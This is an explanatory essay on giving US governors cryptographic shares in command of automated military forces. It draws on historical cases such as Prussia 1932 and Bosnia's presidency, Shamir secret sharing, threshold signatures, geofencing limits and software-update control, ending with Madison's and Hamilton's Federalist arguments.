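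Another governor, Carlos Lacerda, used his police to help the ministers. He governed Guanabara, a state made up of the city of Rio de Janeiro. His officers broke up demonstrations for Goulart with clubs and tear gas, and later fired machine guns, hitting several people. They raided unions, arrested their leaders and seized editions of most of the city's newspapers, though Lacerda's own paper was the only one to escape censorship.

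In 1964, many more governors turned against Goulart. When part of the army rebelled on March 31, the governors of seven states, including Guanabara, São Paulo and Minas Gerais, supported the rebels, while two governors supported President Goulart. The coup succeeded within two days and began a military dictatorship that lasted until 1985.

Rio Grande do Sul was among the seven. It had the same institutions as in the earlier crisis, but its voters had since elected a new governor, Ildo Meneghetti, who had joined the conspiracy. When a general loyal to Goulart took over the Third Army, Meneghetti moved his government to a barracks of the same brigade that had protected Brizola.

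The 1964 coup also raises a problem for a governor's veto. A president facing a military rebellion needs to use loyal forces at home quickly. If Goulart had needed the governors' approval to do so, the seven who supported the rebels could have helped the coup by withholding it, even if they had no troops of their own.

### Prussia, 1932

Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population. Its government, led by Social Democrats, commanded a police force that had spent years protecting the republic from Nazis and Communists. On July 20, 1932, President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree that replaced this government with Germany's chancellor, Franz von Papen, who became commissioner for the state. A second decree that day gave executive power in Prussia to the defense minister, Kurt von Schleicher, and restricted basic rights.

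Papen gave two reasons. An election that spring had left the Prussian parliament without a workable majority, so the old ministers had stayed on as caretakers. Three days before the decree, a Nazi march through Altona, near Hamburg, had led to fighting in which 18 people died, and Papen argued that Prussia could not keep order.

Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, could have told the police to resist but did not. He expected them to lose to the army, which had heavier weapons and now had legal authority over the state. He also could not count on all the police to obey him. Magnus Heimannsberg, who commanded Berlin's uniformed police, was loyal to the republic and popular with his patrolmen, but many other police leaders were preparing for a Nazi takeover. Papen removed Heimannsberg along with the ministers.

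Political support was weak as well. Workers had defeated an earlier coup in 1920 with a general strike, but in 1932 millions were unemployed and could easily have replaced strikers. The decree also came from an elected president whom the Social Democrats had supported against Adolf Hitler a few months earlier. Resisting it by force would have put them in the position of rebels, and they went to court instead.

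The court gave them a partial victory in October. It allowed Papen to run Prussia temporarily but ruled that the ousted ministers still represented the state in the national chamber of state governments. The national government kept control of the Prussian police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of the force, so Papen's takeover had removed an obstacle for the Nazis.

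The transfer worked much as it did at Little Rock, where officers accepted an order that looked lawful and the regional leader lost control of his force. Papen took over a democratic state government by the same legal method Eisenhower used to protect nine students. Anyone designing a quick way to override an obstructive governor should expect that some president will use it as Papen did.

A share in military command might have made it easier for Severing to resist. Using the police to stop Papen would have meant ordering them to shoot at soldiers, and he had good reasons not to do that. Someone who holds a share in command only has to refuse to use it. But Papen removed the ministers from office, and a share attached to the office would have passed to him. An American president cannot dismiss a governor, but a governor could similarly lose her share if the law let the president reassign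 it in an emergency.

### Ethiopia's regional forces

Ethiopia's constitution lets each region keep a police force to maintain order. In the early 2010s, the Somali Region created a "special force" to fight insurgents, according to the Wilson Center's *Dismantling the Regional Special Forces in Ethiopia*. The federal government supported it, and most other regions later copied it. These units had advanced military weapons that ordinary police did not use, and the constitution does not make clear whether regions may have such units.

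In 2020 Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray held its own election after the federal government postponed voting nationwide, and each government came to regard the other as illegitimate. That November, Tigrayan forces attacked federal army bases in the region and the federal government launched an offensive, beginning a two-year war. Special forces from the neighboring Amhara region fought on the federal side, and *Ethiopia starts dismantling regional military forces* mentions that security officials operating there have been accused of severe human rights abuses. Human Rights Watch (2024) had earlier investigated how Tigrayan forces destroyed and looted health facilities in Amhara.

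Regional forces gave Tigray's leaders the means to fight over the political dispute, though the forces did not cause it. They also made the regions afraid of one another. An official quoted in the Addis Standard in 2023 said that regions had begun to see each other as threats and to solve problems by force. He had a motive to say this, because he was defending a federal decision to abolish the special forces, but events in Amhara support his account.

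The federal government announced that decision on April 6, 2023, five months after the peace agreement. Members of the special forces could join the federal army or the police, or return to civilian life. Many people in Amhara believed that without these forces they would be vulnerable to attack from Tigray and Oromia, the regions to their north and south. Some also suspected that the government would disarm Amhara but not the other two regions.

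Nine days later the head of the army declared that regional special forces no longer existed (Fana Broadcasting Corporate, *Chief of Staff of the Army announces dissolution of regional special forces*, 2023). Some of their members had refused to comply, allied with a local militia and fought federal troops. International Crisis Group (2023) reported dozens of deaths that month. Human Rights Watch calls the decision the immediate trigger of the conflict that followed in Amhara.

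In the Wilson Center piece, the legal scholar Zelalem Shiferaw Woldemichael argues that the government had no right to dissolve the forces on its own. He thinks it should first have asked the upper house of parliament, which represents the country's ethnic groups and rules on constitutional questions, whether the regions were allowed to have them. He admits that critics accuse that chamber of favoring the government. Still, a hearing there would have given the regions a part in the decision and might have eased the suspicion that only Amhara was losing its protection.

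Command shares would avoid the worst of these problems. A governor who can only approve or block orders to a federal force cannot attack a federal base or threaten a neighboring state, so her neighbors have no reason to arm against her. But she would also have no forces to resist with if the federal government took her share away. Disarming the regions had severe consequences for Ethiopia's government, but a government might only need to change some software to cancel a governor's share.

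### One army and three votes in Bosnia

Bosnia abolished its regional armies without a new war. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement had divided the country into two largely self-governing entities, the Serb-led Republika Srpska and a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. Each entity had an army, but Elliot Short, of the University of East Anglia, counts three armies because Bosniaks and Croats remained largely separate within the federation's force.

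Short argues that a scandal made the merger possible. A Bosnian company had been trading with Iraq before the 2003 invasion, in violation of a United Nations embargo. The threat of international sanctions pushed local and foreign officials to act quickly.

Bosnia and Herzegovina merged its two entities' armies in steps. NATO (2004) described a halfway stage in which a single chain of command directed both armies' operations, while the entities' defense ministries still recruited, trained and equipped the soldiers. Officials also agreed to cut active forces by 40 percent, to 12,000, and reserves by 75 percent, to 60,000. The entities' armies and defense ministries were abolished at the start of 2006. The gradual pace probably helped, as did the large foreign presence in the country. Ethiopia's government had neither advantage when it tried to do the same with its regional forces in nine days.

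The merged army answers to a three-member presidency made up of a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Voters in Republika Srpska elect the Serb member. All three members must agree before anyone can use the army, so each has a veto. Of the cases here, this arrangement comes closest to giving a regional leader a share in command.

In August 2021 a wildfire spread near Jablanica, south of Sarajevo, and the town asked for army helicopters. Milorad Dodik, the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency, did not consent, and the helicopters stayed on the ground. N1's *Complaint filed against Dodik for refusing army engagement to help with wildfire* (2021) reported that the mayor filed a criminal complaint against him while the fire moved toward a mountain area with many rare species.

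The same thing happened the following spring. According to N1's *Not once did Dodik approve the use of BiH Army helicopters* (2022), the presidency's chairman emailed the members three times asking them to approve new firefighting requests. He and the Croat member agreed each time, but Dodik did not. The chairman's office added that Dodik had stayed away from several meetings on the subject during the previous year. The office was speaking for a political opponent of Dodik, but by both accounts the army could not help without Dodik's consent.

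Requiring everyone's consent does not have to be slow. In FENA's *BiH Armed Forces helicopter engaged in firefighting in Tuzla area*, the defense minister said that a request arrived one evening, the presidency approved it "very quickly," and a helicopter was working by the next morning. The delays came from one member's refusal, so better communications would not have helped.

Firefighting is also among the least dangerous things an army can do at home. Bosnia's rule gives each member the same veto over sending a helicopter to drop water as over sending a battalion to break up a protest. Standing consent for disaster relief would have solved the Jablanica problem without weakening any member's power to block a deployment against protesters.

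It is harder to know whether the veto has prevented misuse, because nobody can count orders that leaders never gave. Serb leaders do seem to care that the army cannot move against them without their representative's agreement. Even with this veto, Dodik has threatened to withdraw Republika Srpska's consent to the joint army and set up a separate one within months, according to the Sarajevo Times' *Dodik consents of the Republika Srpska given on the formation*.

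### Germany's power to end a deployment

In present-day Germany, the national government can act first, and the states have a way to stop it afterward. Article 87a(4) of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, covers threats to the existence or free democratic order of the country or one of its states. According to the Bundeswehr's *Article 87 a (4) of the Basic Law*, the government may use soldiers only if the state in danger is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat and state and federal police are too weak to do so. Soldiers may then help protect civilian property and fight organized, militarily armed insurgents.

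The government does not need the state's consent, but the same article requires it to end the deployment if either chamber of parliament demands it. The chambers are the Bundestag, which voters elect, and the Bundesrat, whose members are ministers of the state governments.

States have between three and six votes in the Bundesrat, depending on their population, and each state must cast all its votes the same way. A majority is 35 of 69 votes, so the seven states with the most votes could end a deployment together, but the state where the soldiers are operating could not end it alone. Under this rule, Governor Faubus could not have kept the army out of Little Rock on his own. However, a state that the federal government was treating unlawfully would also need other states' votes to end a deployment.

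This arrangement avoids the delay that critics of a governor's veto worry about, because soldiers can move before anyone votes. But a short operation might achieve its purpose before the Bundesrat meets. A chancellor who used troops to arrest the opposition could also arrest or threaten state ministers, or ignore the vote and rely on the army to keep obeying. If the forces were automated, designers could keep a chancellor from ignoring the vote by making the machines stop when they received a valid demand from the Bundesrat.

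Germany added this provision to its constitution in 1968 and has never deployed soldiers under it, perhaps because the conditions are strict and the police have been strong enough. There is therefore no evidence of how fast the Bundesrat would act, or whether state governments would vote against a chancellor from their own party.

### Research on counterbalancing

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their armed forces. Political scientists have tried to get around this by comparing many countries at once. They study counterbalancing, the practice of keeping armed bodies outside the regular army's command so that the army cannot easily seize power. These bodies include presidential guards, militarized police and militias.

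A second armed body could make a coup harder to organize, since plotters would have to recruit or neutralize more people. If this effect is strong, countries with such forces should have fewer coup attempts. A second body could also make some armed people more willing to fight back once a coup begins. If only that effect matters, attempts should be just as common but fail more often.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, tested whether governments can prevent coups by counterbalancing the military with separate security forces, using new data across countries and over time and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts against governments that counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, but no less frequent. In the case studies, separate forces worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup and did little to keep plotters from coordinating, which helps explain both findings.

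She also found that creating a new security force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Army officers may resent the new force and want to act before it becomes strong. So a government that sets up a second force to protect itself may be in more danger at first.

An earlier study covering the world from 1961 to 2000, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, reached the more optimistic conclusion that counterbalancing was effective. It used a selection model, a statistical method that analyzes whether a coup is attempted together with whether it succeeds. Plotters usually try only when they think they can win, so the observed attempts are not a random sample. The study's hypothesis was that counterbalancing makes plots harder to coordinate. De Bruin's results cast doubt on that explanation, though both studies found that counterbalancing helps a government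 survive.

Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, so a government has a lot to gain from lowering those odds. But in the book under review, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) warns that armed resistance can turn a coup into a civil war. Brazil came close in 1961, when two sets of federal troops prepared to fight each other. A quick coup might have killed fewer people than a civil war, although it would have started the dictatorship three years earlier.

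Cause and effect are also hard to separate because rulers choose when to build these forces. A ruler who fears a coup may create a new guard just as a plot is forming, which would make the guard look like the cause of the attempt. Another may build one after defeating his rivals, so the guard would seem to explain why he is safe when he already was. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) addresses this timing problem by studying how a failed coup affects a dictator's ability to divide his forces without provoking the army.

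The bigger difficulty for governors is that counterbalancing usually keeps the president in power. A presidential guard answers to the president and defends him against the army, whether he is a dictator or an elected leader. A governor's troops or veto would have to work against the president, so a lower rate of successful coups does not mean that governors could restrain him.

De Bruin's explanation may be more useful than the success rates she reports. If separate forces work by encouraging people to resist, they will lose much of their value when machines replace those people. A state drone fleet that answered to its governor could still resist, but only if the governor was willing to start a fight, and Severing was unwilling to do that. A share in command would let the governor refuse without fighting, provided the machines really could not act without that share.

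## How could a governor's share be built into a command system?

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that an order needs the president and any chosen combination of governors. A designer can choose whether it takes one governor, 17 or 25 to stop an order. It is harder to build a physical machine that can detect whether it is in Arkansas or a foreign country, and to prevent the officials who own it from rewriting its software to skip the check for the governors' approval. Forethought put multi-party authorization and geofencing on its agenda for Congress but did not specify a design for either.

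### Dividing a key

A machine can test whether an order is genuine by checking its digital signature, a number that the sender computes from the text of the order and a secret key. The machine stores only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them, so capturing the machine would not help an enemy forge orders. To give governors a share in command, the designers have to divide the secret key.

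*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. A cabinet that any 26 of the 50 governors could open, but no 25 could, would need about 126 trillion locks.

Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Suppose the secret is 5. The person dividing it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14, and each of three governors gets one of these numbers as her share. Two points determine a line, so any two governors can find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The governors with 8 and 11 see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. The governors with 8 and 14 find a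 rise of 6 over two steps, which also gives 5.

One governor alone learns nothing about the secret. Shamir did the arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 17, so the numbers start again at 0 after 16, as a clock starts again after 12. A fourth governor would get 0, because 5 + 3 × 4 = 17. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one line through the point of the governor who holds 8, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use primes so large that guessing is impractical.

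To require three governors, the designer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a threshold of k governors needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. With a polynomial of degree 25, any 26 of the 50 governors could recover the secret, but 25 together would know no more about it than a single governor does.

Shamir thought the method suited "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests," which fairly describes the governors. He warned that giving every member a veto can paralyze a group. He proposed choosing the threshold k so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block action.

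### Signing an order without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, a company's executives each carry a magnetic card with one piece of the key that signs its checks. A device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and then destroys the key. The whole key therefore exists briefly inside the device. If the Pentagon ran that device, a technician could copy the key the first time the governors approved an order, and the president would no longer need their approval.

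Threshold signatures avoid this. Each governor's device uses her share to compute a partial signature on one order, and enough partial signatures combine into a valid signature on that order alone. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes this as a joint computation "without combining the private/secret key in any single place." NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal agency that sets civilian cryptography standards.

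The earlier line shows roughly how this works. The governors with shares 8 and 11 could recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, since 16 − 11 = 5. Suppose the signature on order number 2 is twice the secret, or 10. Each governor doubles her own share and publishes the result, 16 or 22. Anyone can then compute the signature by doubling the first number and subtracting the second, since 32 − 22 = 10. The governors have produced the signature without computing the secret. This version is useless in practice because anyone could halve 16 and 22 to find the shares. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse.

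The key must also be divided from the start. In Shamir's method, somebody picks the secret, hands out the shares and could keep a copy. Distributed key generation needs no such person, because the governors' devices create the key together and no device ever holds all of it. If a federal agency generated the key instead, the governors would have to trust it to delete its copy.

These techniques are well developed for the signatures in common use today. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026) lists several signature families with efficient threshold versions, but few threshold versions that would withstand a quantum computer, and those often have large keys or signatures or are slow to sign. A military that expects its machines to last for decades would want quantum-resistant signatures.

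A majority of governors, 26, is an awkward threshold for ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant signature standard. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (January 2026) found that, for thresholds between 9 and 32, no existing method combined compatibility with the standard, signatures of normal size and a practical success rate.

Two months later, Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, described a method that works with any number of signers. One version relies on a trusted chip and needs one exchange of messages. The other spreads the work among the signers and needs two exchanges, but it requires at least 2k − 1 share holders. With k = 26, that is 51, one more than the number of governors. In both versions, each signature leaks a little information about the key, so the holders must replace the key after about 16,000 signatures. A state that needed one signature a day would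 take 45 years to reach that limit.

Standards for threshold schemes are further off. In January 2026, NIST invited researchers to submit schemes, and in October it was still hosting talks previewing the submissions.

A simpler design would avoid most of this. Each governor could sign with her own ordinary quantum-resistant key, and the machine could count the signatures. Everyone could then see who had approved the order. But every machine would have to store 50 public keys, and someone would have to update the list whenever a governor's key changed. With a divided key, the machines store one public key, which stays the same when the holders of the shares change. In both designs the machine's software makes the final check, so neither protects the governors from someone who can replace that software.

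### Three rules for using force in one state

Each of the rules below would require the president's part of the key, so no group of governors could start an operation without him. The rules differ in whose approval he needs before the machines can act in a particular state.

| Rule | Whose approval the president needs | Who can block him |
|---|---|---|
| Local rule | The governor of that state | That governor alone |
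| National rule | Any k of the 50 governors | Any 51 − k governors |
| Override rule | The governor of that state, or any k others | That governor together with 50 − k others |

Under the national rule, it takes 25 governors to block if k is 26, a simple majority, and 17 if k is 34, the smallest number above two-thirds. The totals are the same under the override rule, but the local governor has to be one of those blocking.

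The designer starts each rule by splitting the state's key into two parts that add up to it. Suppose the key is again 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 17. The president gets a random number, say 9. The other part must then be 13, because 9 + 13 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The president can't learn anything about the key from the 9 alone, since the other part could be any number.

For the local rule, the designer gives the 13 to the state's governor. For the national rule, he treats the 13 as a new secret and divides it among all 50 governors by Shamir's method. For the override rule, he does both. In a small example with a threshold of two, the line 13 + 2x, taken modulo 17, gives three governors the shares 15, 0 and 2. Any two of them can recover the 13 if the local governor withholds it. A threshold signature can use the same structure, and the schemes Brandão and Peralta invite may have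 access structures other than k of n.

The local rule gives a governor the most power and would have let Faubus stop Eisenhower at Little Rock. It also doesn't protect residents whose governor is the president's ally. Under the national rule, Faubus could not have blocked the order alone, but a governor facing an unlawful deployment would have only one vote in 50, and 26 governors from other states could approve sending machines into her state.

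The override rule is the easiest of the three for a president to satisfy, even though it looks like a compromise between the other two, because he can get approval from either the local governor or any k governors. With k at 26, a governor who wants to keep the machines out of his state has to persuade 24 others to refuse as well. A president whose ally governs the state needs only that ally's approval. Lawmakers who feared misuse more than obstruction could require approval from both the local governor and k others, but that would again give a governor like Faubus a veto.

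The District of Columbia has no governor, so the law would have to name someone else to hold its local share. Otherwise the local rule would either bar the president from using the machines there or let the president use them without anyone's approval.

### How the party split affects the threshold

One party can often supply a majority of governors. Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held 26 governorships and Democrats 24, according to Gooding's *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* (2026). With k at 26, a Republican president could have gotten every approval from his own party. Until the new governors take office, the lowest threshold that requires both parties is 27.

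Democrats then won Republican-held governorships in Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio and Texas. Their victory in Alaska brought them to 30 states, according to PBS News' *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Democrat since 1998 elected governor in Alaska* (2026). With 30 Democratic and 20 Republican governors, the lowest threshold that requires support from both parties is 31. The 20 Republicans could then block an order if they all voted together. If k stayed at 26, the 30 Democrats could approve an order by themselves, and a Republican president would need at least six Democratic governors.

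Any election could therefore leave one party with enough governors to meet a fixed number alone. Even a two-thirds requirement would not always prevent this. Republicans held 34 of the 50 governorships in late 2017, after West Virginia's Jim Justice, elected as a Democrat, switched parties that August.

Lawmakers could instead write the requirement for both parties into the access structure. The designer would split the governors' part of the key again, share one piece among the Democratic governors and the other among the Republicans, and require some approvals from each group. The law would then need to define party membership. This approach is more precise than a high threshold but easier to manipulate, because a governor who wanted to help a president could switch parties, as Justice did.

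Equal shares also give small states as much weight as large ones. Gooding reported that about 75 percent of Americans would live in states with Democratic governors if the election results held. With k at 31, governors representing a quarter of the population could therefore block an order. Shamir showed how to give important people several shares, so a designer could weight the governors by population, much as Germany gives its states between three and six votes. A few large states could then stop a president more easily, though small states would have more trouble doing so without them.

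### Reaching enough governors in time

A governor may be asleep, traveling or without a phone when the president needs approval. Suppose the president has an 80 percent chance of reaching each governor in time, and every governor he reaches approves. Under the local rule, an operation that crosses five states needs approval from all five governors. If their availability is independent, the chance of reaching all of them is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

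The national rule does far better because it doesn't matter which governors answer. The chance of reaching at least k governors is the sum of the chances of reaching exactly k, exactly k + 1, and so on up to 50. On average the president would reach 40 governors, which leaves a comfortable margin.

| Approval needed | If governors' availability is independent | If all are reachable or none are |
|---|---|---|
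| One particular governor | 80% | 80% |
| Five particular governors | 33% | 80% |
| Any 26 of 50 | 99.9998% | 80% |
| Any 31 of 50 | 99.9% | 80% |
| Any 34 of 50 | 98.6% | 80% |

The middle column overstates the chances for the large groups, because the same event can make many governors unreachable. A cyberattack might bring down the network that connects their devices, or most governors might be in one hotel for a conference. In the extreme case, all the governors are reachable 80 percent of the time and none are reachable the rest of the time. The chance of getting 26 approvals then falls to 80 percent, while the chance of getting all five from particular states rises to 80 percent.

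A partial failure could be worse on the day it happened. If an outage cut each governor's chance of being reachable to 40 percent, the president would have less than a 6 percent chance of reaching 26. Such outages are most likely during emergencies, and an enemy could cause one.

Political opposition also reduces the margin, so a threshold that looks almost certain to be met can fail when a fair number of governors disagree. If only 30 governors were willing to approve an order and each was reachable with probability 0.8, the president would get at least 26 approvals only about 26 percent of the time. Even if the threshold could be met reliably, there would be no time to collect approvals once a missile was in flight, so air and missile defense would need standing consent.

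### Telling home from abroad

A governor's share is meant to control the use of machines at home, so a machine must apply the rule only inside the United States. Under the local and override rules, it must also determine which state it is in. The usual tool is a geofence, a boundary stored in software that the machine compares with its own position, which most machines get from satellite signals.

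An attacker can imitate those signals, a technique called spoofing. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean and steered it off course without setting off any alarm on the bridge. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, though an attacker can still record and rebroadcast them.

Encryption helps against foreign enemies, but the governors would also have to worry about the federal government, which owns the machines. The president commands the US Space Force, which operates GPS. Army mechanics could also connect a signal simulator to a machine's antenna in a hangar. The machine might then fly over Arizona while its software calculated that it was in a foreign desert.

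Other sensors would make this deception harder. Inertial sensors track a machine's movements without any outside signal, although their errors grow with time. Software can compare camera images of the ground with stored maps. A president's technicians would have to feed all these systems consistent false data, or replace the maps and the software that reads them, which might take more people and leave more evidence. But each extra sensor can fail in ordinary use and stop a machine that is where it should be.

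Ground stations could instead try to verify a machine's position by sending it a puzzle and timing its reply, since radio signals travel about 300 meters in a microsecond and nothing travels faster. In 2009, *Position Based Cryptography*, by the cryptographers Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky, proved that this approach cannot work in general if several cheaters cooperate, even under the usual assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers.

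For example, suppose there is a station at each end of a ten-kilometer road. Each station sends half of a puzzle, timed so that both halves reach the 5-kilometer mark together. An honest machine there combines them and replies at once. Now suppose the machine is somewhere else, and two cheaters stand at kilometers 4 and 6. Each catches the half from the nearer station early and relays a copy to the other. Each then has the whole puzzle in time to send the nearer station an answer that arrives exactly when an honest one would, so the stations can't tell from the timing that nothing is at kilometer 5.

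The four cryptographers showed that stations can still verify a machine's location if they broadcast more data than the cheaters can store, but nobody could safely assume that the US government lacked the storage. Their impossibility proof also covers only machines that hold no secret from the cheaters. If a sealed chip held a secret that nobody could copy, only the machine containing it could answer the puzzle, and a fast answer would prove that the machine was near the station. A slow answer wouldn't prove that it was far away, because a machine can always wait before replying.

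The software could assume that a machine is in the United States and require the governors' shares unless a trusted station abroad had recently confirmed that the machine was nearby. This would be harder to fool than a geofence that checks for American coordinates, because blocking or faking one signal would turn off the geofence's governors' rule. But it would cause trouble in a war, since enemy territory has no trusted stations and a machine leaving a base would need a temporary pass. The president's own forces would also run the stations, and could move one to Nevada to make machines there appear to be abroad.

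A less technical alternative is to check machines as they leave the country. State inspectors could watch technicians load a key for foreign use onto machines at a port or airfield, and the key could expire after a few months. The rule would then depend on people counting machines at a few places, which they know how to do. Long-range aircraft that take off from Missouri to strike another continent would need a separate arrangement, or an exemption that a president might abuse.

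### The Pentagon's rules on drones at home

The Guard has already worked under a rule that divides consent for using drones at home, but the federal government held the veto. In August 2013, during the Rim Fire near Yosemite, the California Air National Guard flew an unarmed Predator drone to show firefighters where the flames were moving. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had to approve the flight, even though it was helping the state fight a fire within its own borders.

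A February 2015 Pentagon memorandum generally required the defense secretary's approval before the military, including Guard units under a governor's command, could use Defense Department drones to help civilian authorities. It also barred armed drones inside the United States except for training, exercises and testing.

The approval rule resembles a governor's command share with the roles reversed. A governor commanded the crew but needed a federal official's agreement to use the aircraft for some purposes at home. This makes it harder to argue that shared consent over military machines is unworkable in principle. The ban on armed flights also limits the use of weapons at home, no matter who gives the order.

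The rules have two weaknesses as a model for automated forces, though. First, people enforced them, and nothing in the Predator would have stopped it from taking off without Hagel's approval. Second, they were only department policy, so the Pentagon could replace the 2015 memorandum with another in 2018 without a vote of Congress. If a governor's share rested on a similar memorandum, the defense secretary could end it the same way.

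### Succession, lost shares and expiry

Thirty-six states elected governors in November 2026, so a system of shares would have to handle many new holders at once. The governors can replace their shares without changing the key. With the line 5 + 3x in the earlier example, they would keep the 5 and change the slope to, say, 7, giving new shares of 12, 2 and 9. A thief who combined the first governor's old share, 8, with the second governor's new share, 2, would get 14 instead of 5. Shamir recommended changing shares frequently in this way so that an attacker cannot collect them slowly over several years.

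However, old shares still work with one another, so 26 former governors who had kept shares from the same year could rebuild the governors' part of the key. Shamir noted that a share is gone only when even its holder can no longer access it. The safest arrangement would be to keep each share in a device that can sign with it but never reveal it, and to destroy the device when the governor leaves office.

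An outgoing governor poses a more serious problem under the local and override rules, because she holds the entire second part of her state's key. If she belonged to the president's party and had just lost an election, she could give the president a copy before her successor took office. He would then have both parts permanently. Splitting the same key into new parts would not help, because he would already know the whole key. The only remedy would be to create a new key and install a new public key in every machine.

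The process for replacing shares could be used to take a governor's share away. Brandão and Peralta ask what agreement the holders must reach before they replace shares. If any 26 governors could do it, they could issue new shares to 49 states and leave out California. If every governor had to take part, a single governor could keep the old shares in use by refusing. A law could let a majority replace the shares but require that every sitting governor receive one, and a court could check the list of recipients before the machines accepted it.

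The threshold also determines how many shares can be lost before the system stops working. Under the national rule with k at 26, the governors could lose 24 shares and still approve an order. Under the local rule, one lost device would lock the machines out of a state. Giving the lieutenant governor a backup would prevent this, but would also give the president a second person to pressure. The governor's part could instead be divided among three state officials, such as the lieutenant governor, the chief justice and the attorney general, so that the backup worked only if two of them agreed that the governor was dead or unable to act.

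A signature doesn't expire, so the order would have to include an end date. It should also name the place, the machines and the kind of force allowed, and carry a serial number so that nobody can reuse it. In Los Angeles in 2025, the government extended a 60-day call-up by issuing another order. If machines had needed Governor Newsom's share, they would have stopped on the sixty-first day unless he had approved the extension too.

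Short-lived approvals give a governor more control, since she can end a mission by not renewing it, but they also give the mission more chances to fail by accident. If a mission needed one governor's renewal every day, and the president had an 80 percent chance of reaching her each day, the mission would have a 21 percent chance of lasting a week. A governor could renew several days early to avoid this. The machines would also need a clock that their owners could not turn back. Many systems get the time from the same satellites that give them their position.

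### Who controls the software

Every rule above depends on software in the machine that rejects any order without the right signatures. Anyone who can replace that software can remove this check. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to build geofences into its aircraft that kept them out of restricted areas such as airports. In January 2025, it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss.

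If the Pentagon could install updates by itself, the governors' shares would protect their states only until the next update. The machines should therefore accept a change to their authorization software only if the president and governors have signed it, under a rule at least as strict as the one for using force. A national threshold would work better for updates than the local rule, because all the machines run the same software and no single governor should be able to block a repair.

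Requiring signatures for every update would be dangerous, though, because engineers who find a flaw that an enemy is exploiting may need to fix thousands of machines within hours. A designer could put the authorization check on a separate chip that controls the weapons and engines, and let the Pentagon update everything else without signatures. The chip's software could be small enough for experts from the states to examine line by line, and it would rarely need to change. The rest of the system could still send it a false position, so the location sensors would have to connect directly to the chip.

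The governors would also need proof that the machines contained the software their experts had examined. Their technicians could build the program from the source code, compare it with what the factory installed, and inspect machines chosen at random. American nuclear weapons have carried coded locks since the 1960s, and the later locks are designed to disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Similar locks could make replacing the chips across a fleet slow and conspicuous, but a government with its own factories and mechanics could still do it. It could also buy new machines without the chip, unless Congress banned such purchases and someone could check that the ban was obeyed.

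## Could governors' shares stop domestic misuse?

A governor's share in command could stop a president from using armed machines in a state whose governor opposes him, if the rule covered all federal machines and not just the Guard's. It would protect people much less in states whose governor supports him. In 2025 governors split almost entirely by party over sending troops into unwilling states, so the protection would depend heavily on who had won the last election.

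### Madison's numbers

The hope that states could check a federal army is as old as the Constitution. In *The Federalist 46*, published in January 1788, James Madison answered people who feared that the new federal government would build an army and crush the states. He thought voters would never let this happen, but he considered what would follow if they did. He estimated that a country could keep at most one percent of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states, he wrote, could oppose them with a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens.

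Madison's argument relied as much on organization as on numbers. State governments had the people's trust and would appoint the militia's officers. He expected an attack on one state's authority to alarm all the others, which would write to each other and plan resistance together, as the colonies had against Britain.

He also described resistance short of war. People could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, and state legislatures could pass laws to obstruct them. One large state could cause serious trouble, and several neighboring states could create obstacles that the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter." A command share is closer to this kind of resistance than to a militia of half a million, because it lets governors resist by refusing to cooperate.

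The US military is still within Madison's limit on the army. In Brookings' panel discussion *Domestic Deployment of the National Guard* (2024), a former head of the National Guard Bureau put the number of Americans in uniform, including reserves and the Guard, at almost 2 million, or about 0.6 percent of the population. But the militia has shrunk. Madison's figures imply that about one person in six would serve in it, or some 57 million people today. The Guard has fewer than half a million members, and the president can take command of them.

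Automation would make the comparison even less favorable to the states. Madison could assume that a state with many people had a large militia, but the size of an automated force would depend on how much its buyer could afford.

### Hamilton's answer about the militia

Three weeks before Madison's essay appeared, Alexander Hamilton addressed a different fear in *The Federalist 29*, that the federal government would turn the militia itself against the people. Critics of the Constitution imagined the government marching Virginia's militia five or six hundred miles to subdue Massachusetts, then marching the Massachusetts militia south to subdue Virginia.

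Hamilton found this hard to take seriously. The militia would consist of people's sons, brothers and neighbors, and he thought the states would always have the greater influence over it because they would appoint its officers. If a tyrant ordered these men on a long march to enslave their countrymen, he thought they would be more likely to turn around and attack the tyrant. He did think it proper to send one state's militia into another to repel an invasion or put down an insurrection.

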